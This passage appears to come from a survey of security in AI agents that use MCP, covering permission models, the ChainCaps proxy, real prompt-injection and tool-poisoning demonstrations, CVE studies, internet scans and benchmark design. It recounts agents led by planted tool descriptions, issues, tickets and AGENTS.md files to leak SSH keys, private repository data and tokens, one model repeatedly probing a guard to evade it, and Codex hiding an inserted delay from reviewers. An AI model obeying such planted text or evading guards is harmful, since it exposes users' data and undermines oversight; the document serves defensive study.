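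The Tymshare case is a close parallel, but there the compiler's code determined the action and the user chose only the target. With an agent, hostile text can influence both. The author of the invitation has no rights over Dana's email, so a call made on the author's authority should always fail. The host can't apply that rule because the model's output doesn't show which text led to it.

Another approach limits an agent to the rights shared by everyone who delegated the task. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes this and describes any agent acting for a chain of delegators as a potential confused deputy. This helps when one agent passes work to another, since the second can't gain rights that the first lacked. But the stranger who wrote the invitation isn't a delegator, so the assistant would keep all the rights Dana gave it,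 including the right to send her mail.

### How far capabilities can help

Hardy's remedy works well if the user chooses the target before the model reads any outside text. If Dana selects a document and Omar's address, the host can grant only the right to send that document to Omar. A planted instruction could still stop the message, but it couldn't redirect the document to anyone else.

But Dana often wants the agent to find the target. If she asks it to reply to everyone waiting to hear about Tuesday's meeting, the host doesn't know in advance who they are. The host could give the model a capability for every contact, but the model would then choose among them after reading the stranger's text. The compiler's code would always have used the user's capability for debugging output, but a model has no such fixed rule. Capabilities therefore limit the possible damage without ensuring that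 the model uses the right one.

The capabilities also have to stay out of the model's context, since planted text could lead the model to reveal them. A host can keep the capabilities itself and give the model only labels for them, much as operating systems do with open files. Servers now also pass identifiers through the model, such as the one for a shopping basket. Under MCP's guidance, servers must not treat possession of an identifier as proof of who is calling, and should tie it to the signed-in user.

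Mellafe Zuvic takes a simpler approach with ScopeGate, a program that checks each call against lists and spending limits set by the operator. It blocked the change of payout account because the new account wasn't on the approved list. In another test, GLM-5.2 tried to get around ScopeGate for 40 rounds, using the reasons for each refusal, and the program blocked all 29 unauthorised calls. Like a rule that limits Dana's mail to her address book, ScopeGate relies on a list that the model can't change. But if a company has 200 approved suppliers, planted text could still lead the agent to pay the wrong one.

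### Restrictions that travel with data

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a proxy between an agent and its MCP servers to attach rights to the data the agent handles. The proxy gives each piece of data a budget, which is the set of places the data may still go. In the paper's example of cross-tool exfiltration, an agent summarises a confidential salary spreadsheet together with public information from the web, then emails the result.

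When a tool combines several inputs, the output may go only where all the inputs could go and where the tool's own policy allows:

B(output) = Pass(tool) ∩ B(input 1) ∩ B(input 2) ∩ …

Here B is a budget, Pass is the limit set for the tool's output, and ∩ keeps only what the sets have in common. If the salaries allow {display} and the web data allows {display, email}, the summary allows only {display}. The proxy would show the summary to the user but block the email.

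Jiang and colleagues prove that combining tools can't restore a permission that one of the sources lacked, because each step takes the intersection of its sources' permissions. The operator can still authorise an exception with a signed token that works once, for one request and the data behind it. The token is close to a capability in the original sense, because it covers a specific act.

The proxy can't determine which part of the context led to a particular call, so ChainCaps keeps one budget for the whole context and reduces it whenever new data arrives. This is safe, but it can also block legitimate calls. If the operator marked text from strangers as display-only, Dana's assistant could read an invitation and then be unable to email Omar about something else unless someone approved an exception. Resetting the context's budget between tasks reduced wrongful blocks in difficult legitimate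 scenarios from 45% to 20%.

In a May 2026 paper, Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps on 56 hostile tasks and 26 legitimate ones, running each task three times. Without ChainCaps, attack success rates ranged from 25.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 67.8% for Claude Sonnet 4, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Qwen 3.5 in between. With it, they ranged from 0% for Qwen 3.5 to 4.8% for Claude Sonnet 4, and the agents still completed 96% to 100% of the legitimate tasks. Most of the remaining failures involved hidden instructions or the command line, where the proxy couldn't track all the data.

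An attack counted as successful if restricted data reached, or helped to authorise, an action outside its budget. The test therefore measured how well ChainCaps enforced a policy set by carefully written manifests, the files that define each tool's inputs, effects and limits. In a separate comparison, expert manifests blocked 100% of attacks and manifests written with a checklist blocked 90.9%. Naive manifests blocked only 27.3%, and with them the agents completed half of the legitimate tasks.

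A manifest also has to describe a tool's behaviour accurately. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious server could defeat the system by hiding what a tool does or by declaring limits that are too loose. An operator who adds an untrusted server therefore has to review the tool or run it in isolation, rather than rely on its author's manifest.

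## Demonstrations and incidents in real products

Since April 2025, security researchers have published a series of attacks on shipped products that connect to tools through MCP. These demonstrations show that an attack can work on a product people use. In most of them, the researchers attacked their own accounts and machines, so nobody lost real data. A few other reports describe incidents that reached real users, in which somebody tried an attack or faulty software put users' data at risk without any attacker.

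### Invariant Labs' demonstrations

Invariant Labs used the code editor Cursor for the experiments in its notice of 1 April 2025. The user had connected an MCP server written by the attacker, which offered a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions for the model to first read files on the user's computer and pass their contents along in an extra argument. Cursor's agent did so, sending SSH keys, which let their holder log in to remote computers, and a settings file with login details for the user's other MCP servers. Such a file can contain the credentials for a whole automation platform, so one malicious tool could expose many accounts.

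Cursor prompted the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation box did not show the key, even when expanded. In the second experiment, the shadowing attack on an email tool, the agent sent mail to the attacker even when the user had named a different recipient. The changed recipient appeared only in the tool call's arguments.

The notice also names Anthropic, OpenAI and Zapier as susceptible, although both experiments used Cursor. The warning was reasonable, because any client that passes hidden descriptions to a model gives an attacker the same route. But the notice doesn't address whether another model would have followed the instructions. It also doesn't specify which model Cursor was running or how many attempts the researchers made, and it records no reply or fix from Cursor.

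Later that month the company showed a version of the attack in which the tool's description changed after the user had accepted it. According to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), the user had connected a server for WhatsApp and a second server that offered a random fact of the day. The fact server was harmless at first, but then replaced its description with one that contained instructions for using the WhatsApp tool. The agent sent the user's message history to a phone number the attacker controlled. As with Dana's unit converter, the attack did not require the agent to run the fact tool.

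This case met all three conditions for cross-tool exfiltration.

| Condition | What met it | What removing it would have cost the user |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The WhatsApp server could read old messages | The assistant could no longer search or summarise chats |
| Untrusted text | The fact server's new description | A daily fact, or one more prompt to review the changed text |
| Way out | The WhatsApp server could send messages | The user would have to send messages by hand |

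Removing any one of the three would have stopped the attack as Invariant ran it. Removing the untrusted text would have sacrificed the least by far, since a host that refused the changed description would have left WhatsApp fully usable. But that would have protected the user only from this server, and a WhatsApp account also brings in text from strangers. For an assistant that reads incoming messages, blocking sending or requiring the user to approve each recipient and the full text is a more durable defense. Even then, the user has to disconnect the fact server, because a hostile server can collect data through its own tools' arguments, as it did with the adding tool in the Cursor experiment.

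The WhatsApp server's code worked as its developer intended. The weakness was in how the host handled text from another server, so no fix to the WhatsApp server would have solved the problem.

### A public issue and a support ticket

Invariant's next case, in May 2025, used GitHub's official MCP server rather than a hostile one. GitHub stores software projects in repositories, and the server gives an agent access to a user's public and private ones. Anyone with a GitHub account can usually file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers filed one that contained instructions. Then, playing the user, they asked Claude Desktop, running Claude Opus 4, to look at the open issues.

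The agent read the planted issue, gathered information from the private repositories, and published it in a pull request (a proposed change) that anyone could read. The staged data included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move abroad. By default, Claude Desktop asks users to confirm tool calls, but the researchers pointed out that many people choose to always allow them.

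They found no error in the GitHub server's code and argued that GitHub couldn't fix the problem by patching the server alone. They advised limiting the agent to one repository per session. That limit wouldn't have hindered this user, because looking through a public project's issues doesn't require access to private repositories. GitHub later added an optional lockdown mode, which withholds content in public repositories if its author lacks permission to change the project. This mode blocks content from most strangers, but it also hides bug reports that the maintainer of a popular project may want the agent to read.

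The Supabase case, which the security company General Analysis published in mid-2025, had a similar structure. Supabase hosts databases for other companies' applications. In the demonstration, the attacker was a customer of one such application and could only file a support ticket and read the replies. A developer had connected Cursor to the database through Supabase's MCP server, using a role that bypassed the rules limiting which rows each user can see.

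When the developer asked for the latest tickets, the agent read the attacker's ticket and followed the instructions in it. It copied secret access tokens from another table into the ticket's thread, where the attacker could read them. The developer's role covered the token table, so the database's permission check passed for the same reason Tymshare's had.

Supabase responded by recommending read-only access and warning developers against connecting the server to production data. It also changed the server to wrap query results in text that discourages the model from following instructions inside them, though Supabase acknowledges in its documentation that this isn't foolproof. Read-only access is the stronger protection because it would have prevented the agent from writing the tokens into the thread, but it doesn't stop the agent from sending data out through other tools in the session.

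### Server flaws at five organisations

In October 2026 the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin announced that five organisations had fixed the same type of flaw in their MCP servers after he reported it to them. Stanciuc (2026) identifies them in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* as Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate (DINUM) and the Indonesian city of Tangerang.

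The flaw is server-side request forgery. A server accepts a web address, or part of one, from an agent and fetches it without checking where it leads. Anyone who can steer the agent can then make the server contact systems on the organisation's network that outsiders can't reach. The model passes along the bad address, but the fault is in the server's ordinary code, where a developer can fix it.

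Google's case is the best documented. The company's MCP Toolbox for Databases followed redirects without adequate limits and did not check where they led. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 as affected and attributes the danger to an attacker or "a malicious data-driven prompt", meaning that text in the data leads the model to supply the harmful path. Google issued the vulnerability record itself, and MITRE's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026) gives its publication date as 31 July. Google's fix checks destinations against lists of allowed and blocked addresses.

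For JPMorgan, Weaviate and DINUM, Stanciuc relies on Mohiuddin's account. At JPMorgan, a documentation search server had two tools for fetching content. Only one checked addresses against a list of approved domains, while the other fetched any address. JPMorgan introduced the fault when it adapted the component from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller. Mohiuddin rated the finding medium severity and wrote that the bank had deployed a fix. He also wrote that five servers run by US federal agencies, including one for veterans' claims, still had open findings.

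Mohiuddin had predicted in May that if the problem was structural, teams with no shared code or owner would all make the same mistake. Five such teams did, but this is weak evidence that the problem is structural, because he chose which servers to examine and the count of fixes doesn't show how many servers he found to be sound. Developers were also making this mistake in web applications long before MCP existed.

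*Protocol Pivoting*, a May 2026 preprint that also lists Mohiuddin as an author, presents three scenarios in which a planted instruction spreads from one agent to another across different protocols. In one, an attacker gains influence over an agent through an MCP tool, and that agent then delegates work to a second agent that trusts it. The second agent may have permissions that the first lacks.

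The five fixes concern servers that fetched unsafe addresses. None of the published descriptions involves an instruction travelling between agents at those organisations, so the fixes are not evidence that this has happened. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft by the same researcher, describes the spread between protocols as an area for further analysis. Syed tested the draft's scanner on servers built to contain the flaws and left validation on production systems for later. The draft also overstates the gap in the rules. It describes the MCP specification as having no binding security requirements, but the specification does forbid token passthrough, for example.

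### Incidents that reached users

The postmark-mcp case of September 2025 was a real attack on users' email. Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their applications, such as receipts and password resets. A developer unaffiliated with Postmark published postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of JavaScript software. The package let an agent send mail through Postmark, and its first fifteen versions behaved normally. The next version secretly blind-copied every message to the package's publisher.

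The security company Koi found the change and published its findings that month. Postmark announced that it had nothing to do with the package, and the publisher deleted the package from npm. This stopped new installations but didn't remove the copies already running, so users had to uninstall the package themselves and replace any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

Koi estimated that the package was copying 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. The company started from an observed figure of about 1,500 downloads a week. It guessed that a fifth of these, or 300, represented organisations using the package, and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Download counts can overstate use, so the true number of victims could be far lower. Nobody has published a count of the emails actually taken.

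In this case, the agent sent the right person the email that the user wanted, and the package's code added a blind-copy recipient after receiving the call. No text misled the model, so a better model would have made no difference. Showing the user every argument wouldn't have helped either, because the blind copy wasn't among them. Pinning the tool's description would also have failed, because only the code had to change. A user who had pinned the package to an earlier version would have been safe until they updated it.

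Asana, which makes project management software, had an incident that involved no attacker. It released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 and on 4 June discovered a fault that could show one customer's data to another customer's users. The data at risk included tasks, projects and comments, limited to what the connected user could see. Asana took the server offline, fixed the fault and restored service on 17 June. The press reported that the fault affected about 1,000 customers.

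The public reports contained no evidence that anyone had exploited the fault or that any customer had read another's data. Again, the model did not cause the fault. Asana's server was responsible for keeping customers' data separate, and an agent cannot detect that a well-formed result belongs to another company.

### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, by Gal Weizman and Omer Samet (22 October 2026), describes the most recent incident. Forever's monitoring software had stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer as the agent tried to install a package from a malware campaign that had gone unnoticed for roughly two years. An AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder had misled the agent. AGENTS.md is a common format for coding agents' instruction files, and this one looked like ordinary engineering notes.

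Coding agents treat AGENTS.md files as instructions from the project's owner, which is usually correct. Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, notes that Claude Code has its own file format but since September also reads AGENTS.md if its own file is missing. But a Downloads folder isn't a project, and its files come from all over the web. According to Forever Security, an AGENTS.md file planted there led an agent to rewrite its own configuration, after which it could install malware or hand over the user's login token.

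Nobody knows how the file got there. Weizman and Samet propose that a website saved it without the user's involvement, because a web page can start a download and choose the file's name and contents. They built such a page, and the attack worked from start to finish. On OpenAI's Codex they used the attacker's own file and the live package inside an isolated virtual machine, and they also reproduced the attack on Claude Code. These tests are strong evidence that the route works, but not that the attacker used it on this customer.

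Press coverage blurred the distinction between what happened on the customer's machine and what happened in the laboratory. According to the summary of *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026), the planted file tricked Codex into installing malware. That happened in the laboratory's virtual machine. Forever reports that on the customer's machine, the software blocked the installation before any code ran.

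A similar attack was already public when Forever presented this one as a kind that the industry had not documented. In April 2026, NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* described a demonstration in which a malicious software library wrote an AGENTS.md file into a project. Codex then added a five-minute delay to the user's program and left the change out of its summary for reviewers. In NVIDIA's version, the attacker's code was already running on the machine, a much stronger starting position than owning a website. Forever added delivery through the browser and a case outside the laboratory.

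Forever Security concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed, just as a browser is when it displays a fraudulent page. I agree that neither is a bug, but the agent's design could change. As the post explains, operating systems already ask for approval before running a program downloaded from the internet, and a coding agent could do the same before following a downloaded instruction file. Until agents do this, users can avoid starting them in the Downloads folder.

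The post's exposure figures need caution. In Forever's telemetry, about half of its customers ran a coding agent inside the Downloads folder, and about a quarter of agent sessions opened a browser. Forever's customers are companies, so "half" could mean that one employee at each of those companies did this once. The executive summary gives a looser version, in which half the companies had employees running such assistants and every one of those employees who used a browser was exposed. But an employee who never starts an agent in the Downloads folder would not be exposed this way. Cornelißen points out that nobody has independently checked the figures and that Forever sells monitoring for AI agents.

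### How far the cases can be generalised

| Case | Planted text misled a model | Effect on real users | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, April 2025 | Yes | None | None recorded in the notice |
| WhatsApp server, April 2025 | Yes | None | No fault in the server to repair |
| GitHub server, May 2025 | Yes | None | Optional lockdown mode |
| Supabase server, mid-2025 | Yes | None | Read-only advice and warnings around results |
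| Five organisations' servers, 2026 | Possible route, but the fault was in code | None reported | Fixes to the code |
| Asana server, June 2025 | No | About 1,000 customers affected | Server taken offline and repaired |
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | No | Copied email, amount unknown | Publisher deleted the package |
| File in Downloads, October 2026 | Yes | Attempt blocked on one customer's machine | No change to the agents |

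Users' data was exposed in two cases, the Asana fault and the postmark-mcp theft. In both, the model worked properly and the server's code was at fault, so a company that tested only whether its model resists planted instructions would have missed them. The cases in which text misled a model were confined to laboratories, except for the one involving the Downloads file, where the attempt was blocked. Developers could fix faulty code completely, but for misled models they mostly offered narrower permissions, warnings and advice.

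Eight cases are too few to conclude that hijacking seldom harms anyone, and hijackings are probably harder to notice than hostile packages. A hostile package leaves a line of code that anyone can find later, while a misled agent may leave only a log of permitted calls to trusted tools, which looks much like a user's own work. Companies that discover such a theft may also not want to publicise it.

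A case report can establish, with a single success, that an attack path exists in a product people use, and other people can often repeat the attack. It doesn't establish how often the attack works, since a researcher might try it thirty times and publish the one success. None of the demonstrations here came with a success rate, and a result on Cursor or Claude Desktop in spring 2025 applies to models that both products have since replaced.

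It is just as unclear how often attackers use these paths. SmarterArticles cites a July 2026 report by the security company Check Point, in which detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May and approached 1% of all prompts the company observed. This suggests that planted instructions are spreading, but a detection can be a false alarm, a researcher's test or an attempt that the model ignored, so the figures don't measure successful attacks.

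Security vendors published most of these cases. Invariant, General Analysis, Koi and Forever all had products or services to sell, and Invariant's notice recommends the company's own tools as a defence. This commercial interest is little reason to doubt that an attack works, especially when others can repeat it. Claims that an attack is new, that half of all companies are exposed, or that ordinary users should worry deserve much more caution, because they usually rest on data that only the vendor holds. Asana was reporting its own fault, so it had an incentive to describe the problem as small.

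## Vulnerability records and scans of deployed servers

Each case report covers one product or incident. To find out which faults recur, researchers have counted public vulnerability records, examined the listings and code of published servers, and contacted servers on the open internet.

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record is a public entry for one flaw in one product. An authorised organisation, often GitHub or the product's maker, assigns the flaw a number and describes the fault, the affected versions and usually the fix. Most records also have a severity score from 0 to 10, where 7 or more is high and 9 or more is critical. The score estimates how bad an attack could be, whether or not anyone has carried one out.

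In *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, He, Patel and Wang (2026) searched for vulnerability records from January 2025 to February 2026 that mentioned MCP. They found 119, or 108 after removing duplicates and invalid entries. In 72 of these, "MCP" meant something else, such as a type of chip packaging. They also dropped eight records that mentioned the protocol only in passing and four that were incomplete or unconfirmed, which left 24.

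Of the 24 flaws, 14 were rated critical and seven high, together 87.5%. Two thirds were command injection, path traversal or remote code execution. Command injection makes an attacker's input part of a command that the computer runs. Path traversal uses input to lead a program to files outside the folder it should stay in. Remote code execution lets an attacker run code on someone else's machine. He and colleagues attributed 18 of the flaws (75%) to poor checking of input. Of all 24, eleven were in servers, eight in clients, and five in the software development kits (SDKs) used to build both.

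The sample is small and depends on the researchers' choices. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, ran a very similar search in February 2026. It returned 116 records, from which they accepted 35 flaws in open-source servers alone, while He and colleagues kept 11 server flaws. He and colleagues' set also omits a critical flaw in MCP Inspector, an official tool for testing servers, although they mention it in their review of earlier work.

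The dates are even less reliable. Twenty of the 24 records gave only a year, which the researchers' software stored as 1 January, so 14 flaws appear to date from January 2025. The paper treats seven records in January 2026 as a separate burst, but at least six of those must have placeholder dates too.

### Ordinary faults and how planted text reaches them

None of the 24 records is classified as tool poisoning or prompt injection. This is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because CVE records mostly cover faults that a product's developers can fix, whereas a hostile tool description works as its author intended. Most of the flaws on the list are of kinds that programmers knew about long before language models, and He and colleagues point out that attackers can exploit the server flaws without involving a model.

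How an attacker can exploit a given fault in a server's code depends on who can send the server requests. Anyone can call a tool on a remote server that has no login. A server on a user's laptop normally takes calls only from that user's assistant, so an outsider would have to plant text that leads the model to call a tool with a harmful value.

For example, the security company Cyata found three faults in Anthropic's official git server. The server lets an agent use Git, a program that tracks changes to software projects.

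| Record | Fault | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68143 | One tool could create a repository in any folder the server could reach | Anthropic removed the tool |
| CVE-2025-68144 | The server passed arguments to git unchecked, so git could mistake a value for an option and overwrite a file | The server rejects such values and checks that the argument refers to something in the project's history |
| CVE-2025-68145 | A server restricted to one repository did not properly check that requests stayed inside it | The server checks each path against the restriction |

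According to Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic's Official Git MCP Server*, an attacker able to plant text in the agent's context could use these faults to delete files or read them into that context. If the user had also connected the filesystem server, the attacker could run code. As with cross-tool exfiltration, a reviewer who examined only the git server would have underestimated the danger.

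Anthropic accepted the reports in September 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server*. The September release removed the repository-creating tool, and a December release fixed the other two faults. Cyata advises users to run version 2025.12.18 or later.

He and colleagues count all three faults as critical, which is hard to reconcile with the published scores. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates that flaw 6.3, or medium. The vulnerability tracker Intruder lists both that score and a 7.1, or high, from an older version of the scoring system. OSV's *GHSA-5cgr-j3jf-jw3v* (2025) rates the flaw in the repository-creating tool as moderate. If all three faults counted as medium, the share of flaws in the dataset rated critical or high would fall from 87.5% to 75%.

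The official servers were not meant for production. Their security policy, reproduced in Glama's *Security Policy*, describes them as educational examples and excludes them from vulnerability reporting. A fault in one can still spread to other servers, because developers learn from examples.

Faults in an official SDK can spread even further. The TypeScript SDK originally shipped with its protection against DNS rebinding switched off. In this attack, a malicious website switches its domain name to the address of the visitor's computer, which can let the page reach an MCP server running there. Version 1.24.0 turned the protection on. Another flaw in the SDK let a specially written template tie up the processor and stall a server. He et al. list 1.25.1 as both the last affected version and the fixed one, so a later release is safer.

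Repairs to other servers have been slower and less complete. Shi and colleagues combined their 35 records with 18 flaws reported in the issue trackers of popular servers, giving 53 flaws in 45 servers. Of these flaws, 43 (81%) let untrusted input reach a sensitive operation, such as a system command or a database query. Developers took an average of 37.3 days to fix a flaw after its public disclosure, and a typical fix changed several files. Four of the 41 repairs the researchers examined left the flaw exploitable. The maintainer of one server that converts web pages to text added a filter for dangerous addresses, but a user pointed out that attackers could still get around it.

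### OX Security's claim of a systemic flaw

In April 2026 the company OX Security announced a "critical, systemic vulnerability" at the core of MCP. The claim concerns stdio, which a host uses to connect to local servers. The host starts such a server by running a command from its configuration, so anyone who can change the configuration can run their own commands on that machine.

According to OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, every developer who builds on the official SDKs inherits this exposure. The company ran commands on six live services and listed CVE records for ten products, two of which share a number. In most of these products, an outsider or ordinary user could enter server settings through a web interface. In the code editor Windsurf, planted text was enough for an attack, with no action by the user. OX also got nine of 11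 MCP registries to accept a test package.

Anthropic declined to change the protocol. *Ox Security Report*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, quotes the company's reply to OX, which called the behaviour "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and the design "a secure default". OX made that wording public. According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, Anthropic had issued no public statement of its own, and the only word it had said on the record was "expected".

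The Model Context Protocol project's security policy takes the same position in more detail. A local server is a program that the user has chosen to run, so a malicious one can already execute code, and the SDK is not designed to contain it. The protocol relies on the client for the safeguard. As the security company Cantina explains, a client that installs a local server must show the exact command, warn that it may be dangerous and get the user's explicit approval.

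I think OX correctly identified faulty products but was wrong to present them as one flaw in the protocol. A local launch is supposed to run a command, and the fault is in applications that let an untrusted person or a misled model choose the command. Smimite, an engineer who audited his company's server in response to the report, also found the technical result narrower than the headline.

OX's proposal that the SDKs run only approved commands is still worth considering. OX says this would protect every dependent project at once. The DNS rebinding fix is a precedent, since a safer default in one SDK reached each project that updated. But a list of approved commands would stop fewer attacks than OX suggests, because one of the flaws in its own table lets attackers bypass such a list.

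OX's large numbers reflect how widely people use MCP much more than how many systems an attacker could take over. The 150 million figure is for software downloads, and the 200,000 figure is an upper estimate. OX counted about 7,400 public servers with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected systems. An outsider who can reach a server over the internet doesn't necessarily control the command that starts it. OX demonstrated that control on six live services.

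### What scanners found on the open internet

The largest scan of running servers is by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They collected 28,715 candidate addresses from Shodan and a similar search engine, FOFA, then sent each one an MCP greeting. Of these, 7,973 answered as live servers. The researchers checked 100 of the live servers by hand and confirmed that 99 were MCP servers.

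Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without any authentication. Another 2,312 used a fixed token or key, and 2,428 used OAuth.

Zhou and colleagues then tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. On 114 servers, anyone could register a client and choose the address where it would receive sign-in codes, for much the same reasons as in the proxy case. To exploit this, an attacker still has to get a user to follow a link and approve the request. On 81, the server did not require the check that ties a sign-in code to the client that requested it.

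The finding that all 119 tested servers had a flaw doesn't generalize to the other OAuth servers. The researchers selected the 1,118 that advertised open client registration, because they could test those without arranging access. They then removed duplicates, broken servers and 316 servers behind strict company access controls. The remaining 119 were under 5% of the OAuth servers. They were chosen for the feature that caused the most common flaw, and the sample excluded many of the best-guarded systems.

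Sign-in systems outside MCP do almost as badly on such tests. Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen (2022), cited by Zhou and colleagues, found at least one unaddressed threat at 97 of 100 ordinary OAuth providers. The 100% figure is therefore poor evidence that MCP made sign-in worse, though the individual flaws still need fixing.

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, went beyond sign-in and tested how servers behaved. Padilla, an independent researcher, gathered addresses from 11 sources, including registries, code libraries and internet search engines. Four scans in July 2026 confirmed 640 different servers, and Padilla audited 414 of them with a program called Corvus. After manual checks, the audit led to 68 vulnerability reports. The published reports include one on a document search tool that passed user input straight into a database query and one on a fetching tool that could reach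 its cloud provider's internal systems.

In the paper's audit, 91.8% of servers lacked OAuth, but a server without OAuth can still be protected by a secret key. The figure is also higher because the audit excluded servers that required a login before answering the opening greeting.

### How Padilla counted tool poisoning

Padilla reports signs of tool poisoning on 47 of the 414 servers, or 11.4%. Corvus reached this total with several kinds of test:

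- It searched tool descriptions for 47 known patterns of hostile wording, such as phrases telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions. That the number matches the count of servers is a coincidence.
- It sent the server a fake tool definition inside an ordinary argument, then checked whether the definition turned up in the tool list or in a later reply.
- It requested the tool list twice, either 30 seconds apart or before and after a call, and looked for changes that the server had not announced.

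Each test can flag something harmless. A security tool might quote hostile phrases to explain what it detects, and a search tool might repeat whatever it receives. A developer could also update a server between the two requests. Later tests of defences measure how often description scanners raise such false alarms.

Corvus gives each finding a confidence score out of 100. A match on wording alone scores below 40, which is too low for the main output. If the total of 47 servers uses the same cut-off, Corvus flagged none of them for wording alone. Padilla gives one total for all the tests, calls such counts estimates, and has not yet measured the tests' accuracy against known cases. The 47 servers are therefore worth inspecting, but the number that would try to mislead an agent could be much smaller.

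An earlier study by Hasan and colleagues (2025), cited by Zhou and colleagues, reported tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers, compared with Padilla's 11.4%. Hasan and colleagues analysed source code, while Padilla tested running servers, so the difference doesn't show that poisoning became more common.

### Registries and silent changes

People find servers to install in catalogues called registries. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) examined 67,057 registry entries and found that anyone could publish a server with little security review. Some entries had dead links, pointed to empty projects or lacked the settings needed to run. Others leaked credentials, such as GitHub access tokens, which could let an attacker take over the server's code.

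Li and Gao also found servers that an outsider could hijack. A registry often only links to a project on GitHub, so anyone who takes over that project or the linked address controls what users install. A user could choose a legitimate server and receive an attacker's code under the same name.

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) measured how often entries change in the public MCP registry, covering all 21,643 servers in it in August 2026. Among servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed what they advertised, and 40.6% had done so silently. Another 4.2% had moved to a different host while keeping their registry identity, and the protocol does not reveal this move to clients that already use the server.

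Most of these changes are probably routine updates, so they don't measure how often developers turn malicious, but they make pinning harder to use. If about half of these servers change their listings over time, a client that asks for approval after every change will mostly ask about harmless ones, and users may start approving changes without reading them.

Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers and found apparent high-severity problems in 11.14%. After checking several hundred findings by hand and correcting for false alarms, Kraishan lowered the figure to about 7.6%. Raw counts from other scans, including Padilla's, could fall by a similar amount or more if corrected for false alarms.

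### Why the percentages differ

Published estimates of the share of servers that anyone can use without logging in range from under 10% to over 40%, mostly because the studies counted different things.

| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | 14,353 registry servers with available source code | 9.57% appeared to accept network connections without authentication |
| Padilla | 464 live servers on 21 July 2026 | 106 (23%) offered tools without any credential |
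| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live remote servers | 40.55% had no authentication, and about 70% had no OAuth |
| Padilla | 414 audited servers | 91.8% had no OAuth |

Many servers in a registry are meant to run on the user's own computer, where they don't need to accept connections from strangers, so including them lowers Kraishan's rate. Zhou and colleagues counted only servers that responded over the internet, which should all require a login unless their owners meant them to be public. Padilla's rate for open servers is lower than that of Zhou and colleagues, probably because the two studies found their servers in different places.

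Zhou and colleagues counted each combination of address and port as a separate server, and 387 of the 1,118 they examined closely were duplicates. One company running many copies of an open server would therefore raise the 40.55% figure without increasing the number of operators who run open servers.

The date of a scan can matter almost as much. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later. Many were presumably experiments or temporary test copies. A server that runs for one afternoon counts as much in that day's total as one that a company has relied on for a year.

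### From an exposed server to a harmed user

An open server harms someone only if an attacker finds it and it holds something valuable or can do something damaging. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer system that its owner had mistakenly put online without a login. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records containing names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The researchers reported it and obtained a CVE record.

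Padilla counted 687 tools that appeared to run system commands without requiring a credential. The count relies on the tools' names and descriptions, and some of the tools may run in isolated environments where a command can do little damage. Any that can do real damage endanger the server's operator first, and also the agent's user if the server holds the user's data or can act on their accounts.

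A few popular listings account for most installs, so one flaw in a popular server could affect more people than flaws in thousands of rarely used servers. To estimate how many people are at risk, a researcher would have to weight each flaw by the server's number of users and by what the server can access, which none of these scans does.

Zhou and colleagues used their own accounts and did not complete attacks against real users, and Padilla did not keep any data that a test might have exposed. This was the right way to treat other people's systems, but it means the scans found weaknesses without showing whether anyone had exploited them.

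Internet scans also miss servers that run on a user's own computer, which Padilla thinks may be the majority. A stranger cannot reach such a server directly, but it may have access to the user's files and passwords. An attacker would have to go through the agent, so the risk depends on how the model responds to planted text, which no scan of servers can measure.

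## Benchmarks of poisoned tool descriptions

Researchers use benchmarks to measure how models respond to planted text. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases that runs the same attacks on different models.

### How a benchmark is built

Each case needs a legitimate task, a set of tools, one altered element, a model, and a rule for deciding whether the attack succeeded. Dana's unit converter would make a typical case. The task is to email Omar, the tools come from the email server and the converter, and the altered element is the converter's description, which contains a false claim about an outside address. The tester gives all this to a model and checks the address in its call to the email tool. The tester then runs the case again with an accurate description to see whether the model makes the same mistake anyway.

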